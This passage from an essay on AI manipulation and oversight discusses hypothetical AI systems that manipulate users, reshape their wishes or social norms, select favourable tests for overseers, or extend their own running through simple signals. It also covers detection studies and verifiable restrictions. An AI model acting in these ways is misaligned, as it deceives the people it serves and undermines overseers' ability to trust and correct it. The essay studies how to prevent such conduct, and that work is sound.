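People help each other without resolving how counsel differs from manipulation, and many wrong intuitions are harmless. Byrnes points out that the moon seems to follow him at night, yet he could still calculate its orbit at NASA. But he would do that using physics instead of his intuition. A capable system might likewise predict people using concepts that have nothing to do with manipulation, in which case its desire to avoid manipulating them would not constrain its plans.

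Several commenters think he concedes too much. One defines deception without mentioning free will. On this definition, A deceives B by telling B falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give B false beliefs, which B then acts on in a way that serves A. This covers the slanted report, which gives users the wrong impression of the fees, but not the prosecutor, whose judge believes exactly what the evidence supports, or a system that makes people dependent by changing their wishes.

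Harms objects that pursuing a goal has a clear meaning in control theory, where a system controls for something if it keeps pushing an error towards zero. Byrnes agrees that such concepts exist but thinks they capture only part of the ordinary idea of wanting.

Byrnes's argument is most convincing as a warning against simply copying human intuitions into a machine. It does not show that every distinction disappears once choices become predictable. In the household model, an observer knows exactly how wishes and reports produce choices, yet choices still follow wishes more closely after the plain report than after the slanted one. The difficulty is in deciding which wishes are the person's own, and the four-case argument about Professor Plum shows how hard that is even for a human judge. Byrnes presents his conclusion as a current guess.

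### Explaining without steering

One way to avoid the problem would be a system that informs people but is indifferent to what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this has a lot in its favour, but he rejects it because he wants AI to explain important and unfamiliar ideas. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries other explanations until she understands. This means trying to change the student's beliefs, which may in turn change what she wants. An indifferent system would have no reason to correct a misunderstanding.

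A commenter suggests that the system should only try to make sure people understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to influence their conclusion. The household system could earn a point whenever a user can correctly state the fees, whether or not she then stops it. Unlike the indifference methods, this would reward it for informing her. But the designer would have to choose which facts to test, and the system might neglect other facts that mattered more to her.

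Good intentions are not enough to distinguish counsel from manipulation. Another commenter points out that someone patiently explaining a conspiracy theory may be as sincere as someone explaining a difficult truth, and may not be able to tell which of the two they are doing.

### Cooperation between parts of a mind

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes with a reason to think a precise concept of non-manipulation exists. He argues that general intelligence plausibly works by splitting problems into smaller ones and passing these to different parts of the mind. A part could often do better at its own task by taking over the others, but a mind whose parts regularly did this would be bad at complicated tasks. A capable mind must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the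 same solution. He admits that this argument does not show what the solution is.

Byrnes answers with the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater and wants to look nice in it that evening. The only quick method is a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. The part of the mind working on the drying does not solve this by removing the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no separate parts in the sense that Wentworth's argument requires. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where a person focuses on one area but interprets it in the context of the whole. The wider goal stays active and determines which plans seem good.

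One commenter replies that the drying part would have no reason to delete the other goal but might take attention away from it, as happens when people become absorbed in a small task and forget why they started it. Byrnes agrees but adds that people usually notice the failure afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter thinks Wentworth's point survives even if the mind works on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder for her later self, but she would not seriously consider making herself vomit so that she would be hungrier and buy more. Why she treats her later self this way still needs an explanation.

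Byrnes draws the lesson that an AI system should take its supervisor's preferences into account and drop any plan that would bother her, but this gives no protection if the system can change what bothers her.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the solution may not transfer to a system and its user. The parts of a mind contribute to the same plans, so they share a test of success. If one part corrupts another, the plans fail; for example, the sweater shrinks or the shopping does not get done. A household system that makes its user dependent may have no such failure to learn from, because everything is going well by the standard of her new wishes.

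### Learning human judgements case by case

A designer could train a system on many human judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, instead of looking for a precise definition. Byrnes worries that these judgements could shift. A system that wanted as much pleasure as possible, and also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted, with each step acceptable by the standards of the time. He is unsure how serious this problem is, because a system that cared about norms might notice the pattern and object to it.

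Some commenters think that learned judgement would be good enough, especially if the system asked people about borderline cases. One imagines an honest system that likes pink ponies and openly admits that it describes futures with ponies more attractively, so people could tell it to stop. Another replies that such a system would search for messages that produce ponies without seeming manipulative, and that these might appal the person receiving them if she could see the whole process from outside.

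*Legitimate Deliberation* proposes that AI should learn which changes of belief are legitimate. It starts from a simpler idea, endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim x if, on learning that his probability for x lies in some range, she would put hers in that range too. *Legitimate Deliberation* writes this as

P₁(x | P₂(x) ∈ [a, b]) ∈ [a, b]

where P₁ is Alice's probability and P₂ is Bob's. Bob could also be Alice's future self. People usually endorse their future opinions, because they expect to know more, but not the opinions they will have when drunk or exhausted.

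The post warns against training a system to maximise endorsement, because the system would probably find messages that people endorse for bad reasons. It adds that a system that trusts all the feedback it will ever receive might manipulate people into approving of the manipulation. The proposed system would instead discount feedback that it judged illegitimate, including anything obtained by manipulating people, so it would gain nothing from manipulation.

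However, the system would first have to recognise manipulation. The post lists dozens of features that can make reasoning trustworthy, from valid logic to the absence of a preferred conclusion, and assumes that no simple theory covers them all. It expresses the hope that a system with roughly the right idea would work with people to improve it, but also says that missing even a few methods of manipulation could be catastrophic. A commenter adds that people have conflicting ideas about legitimacy, so different starting points could lead to different results.

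Learned judges already exist for narrower purposes. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They checked it using annotations of 499 AI responses, including 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, and used it only for conversations about public policy, where they had validated it. But the frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict how much the AI influenced people, so counting them is a poor substitute for measuring influence.

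Some tactics also cannot be detected from the messages alone. *CogManip* (2026) gives rules for recognising 15 tactics. The rule for fabrication requires comparing what the AI says with its private reasoning, so a judge who saw only the conversation could not apply it.

### Narrower properties that a verifier could check

A verifier might still be able to check simpler properties that block particular kinds of steering. One reply to Wentworth suggests that each part of a mind has a limited set of actions, which may keep it from interfering with the others. When someone plans a trip to a shop, the plan can include turning left at the lights, but the part of her mind that makes the plan has no action for changing what she wants. A designer could restrict a system's messages in the same way.

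Suppose the household system's only message is a form that lists every change and fee in a fixed order, and a separate program copies the figures from the accounts. A verifier could prove, without a model of the user, that the same accounts always produce the same form, whatever the system's goal. The system's choice of message then has no influence, compared with 0.714 bits when it could choose between two slanted reports. The proof does not cover what the system does to the accounts, and the person who designed the form could still slant it.

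The guarantee comes from taking the choice of signal away from the system. Keeping messages short would not be enough on its own, because the system in the vigilance example doubled the number of times it ran using only the signals "continue" and "stop."

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants talked with an AI, while a comparison group read fixed cards that favoured one side. The conversations changed beliefs more often than the cards did for public policy and investments. For supplements, an AI instructed not to deceive people was less likely than the cards to strengthen existing beliefs. A fixed format may therefore reduce influence in many cases, but not always. The study did not test balanced cards.

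Disclosure rules restrict what a message must contain. Costello and colleagues tested a basic version by instructing an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it refused to promote the theory, or failed to try, in about 15% of those conversations. Its ability to argue against them fell only from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. Even a proof that every claim was accurate would therefore not guarantee an accurate overall impression. (This experiment proved nothing of the kind, since the rule was only an instruction and another AI system did the fact-checking.)

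A stronger rule would require the system to disclose its aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective as a critical feature of manipulation, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users. If a verifier could confirm the stated aim, a user of the household system would know to distrust a slanted report. But disclosure would not protect the judge, who already knew that the prosecutor wanted a conviction. To protect her, a rule would also have to cover the choice of evidence. Under such a rule, the overseer of an AI system that writes software would choose the tests, and the system would report every result. This would prevent the system from selecting favorable tests, though the overseer might still choose poor ones.

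An independent source of information can help even when the first source remains biased. If a second investigator always told the judge the truth, all 1,000 of her verdicts would be correct, whatever the prosecutor did. Even a less reliable investigator could not make a rational judge worse off on average, as long as she knew how reliable he was. The second conversations in the conspiracy experiments had a similar effect on ordinary people. In the fourth experiment, the corrections reversed the effect of misleading arguments but preserved the effect of arguments against the theories. However, the corrections came immediately and targeted claims that the researchers already knew to be false.

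The benefit depends on whether the sources are really independent. Suppose a user follows the majority of three sources, each of which has a 10% chance of being slanted. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are slanted is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three use the same AI model and share its faults, the chance is still 10%. A verifier could check that the sources cannot communicate with one another. It would be much harder to show that three models trained on similar data do not make the same mistakes.
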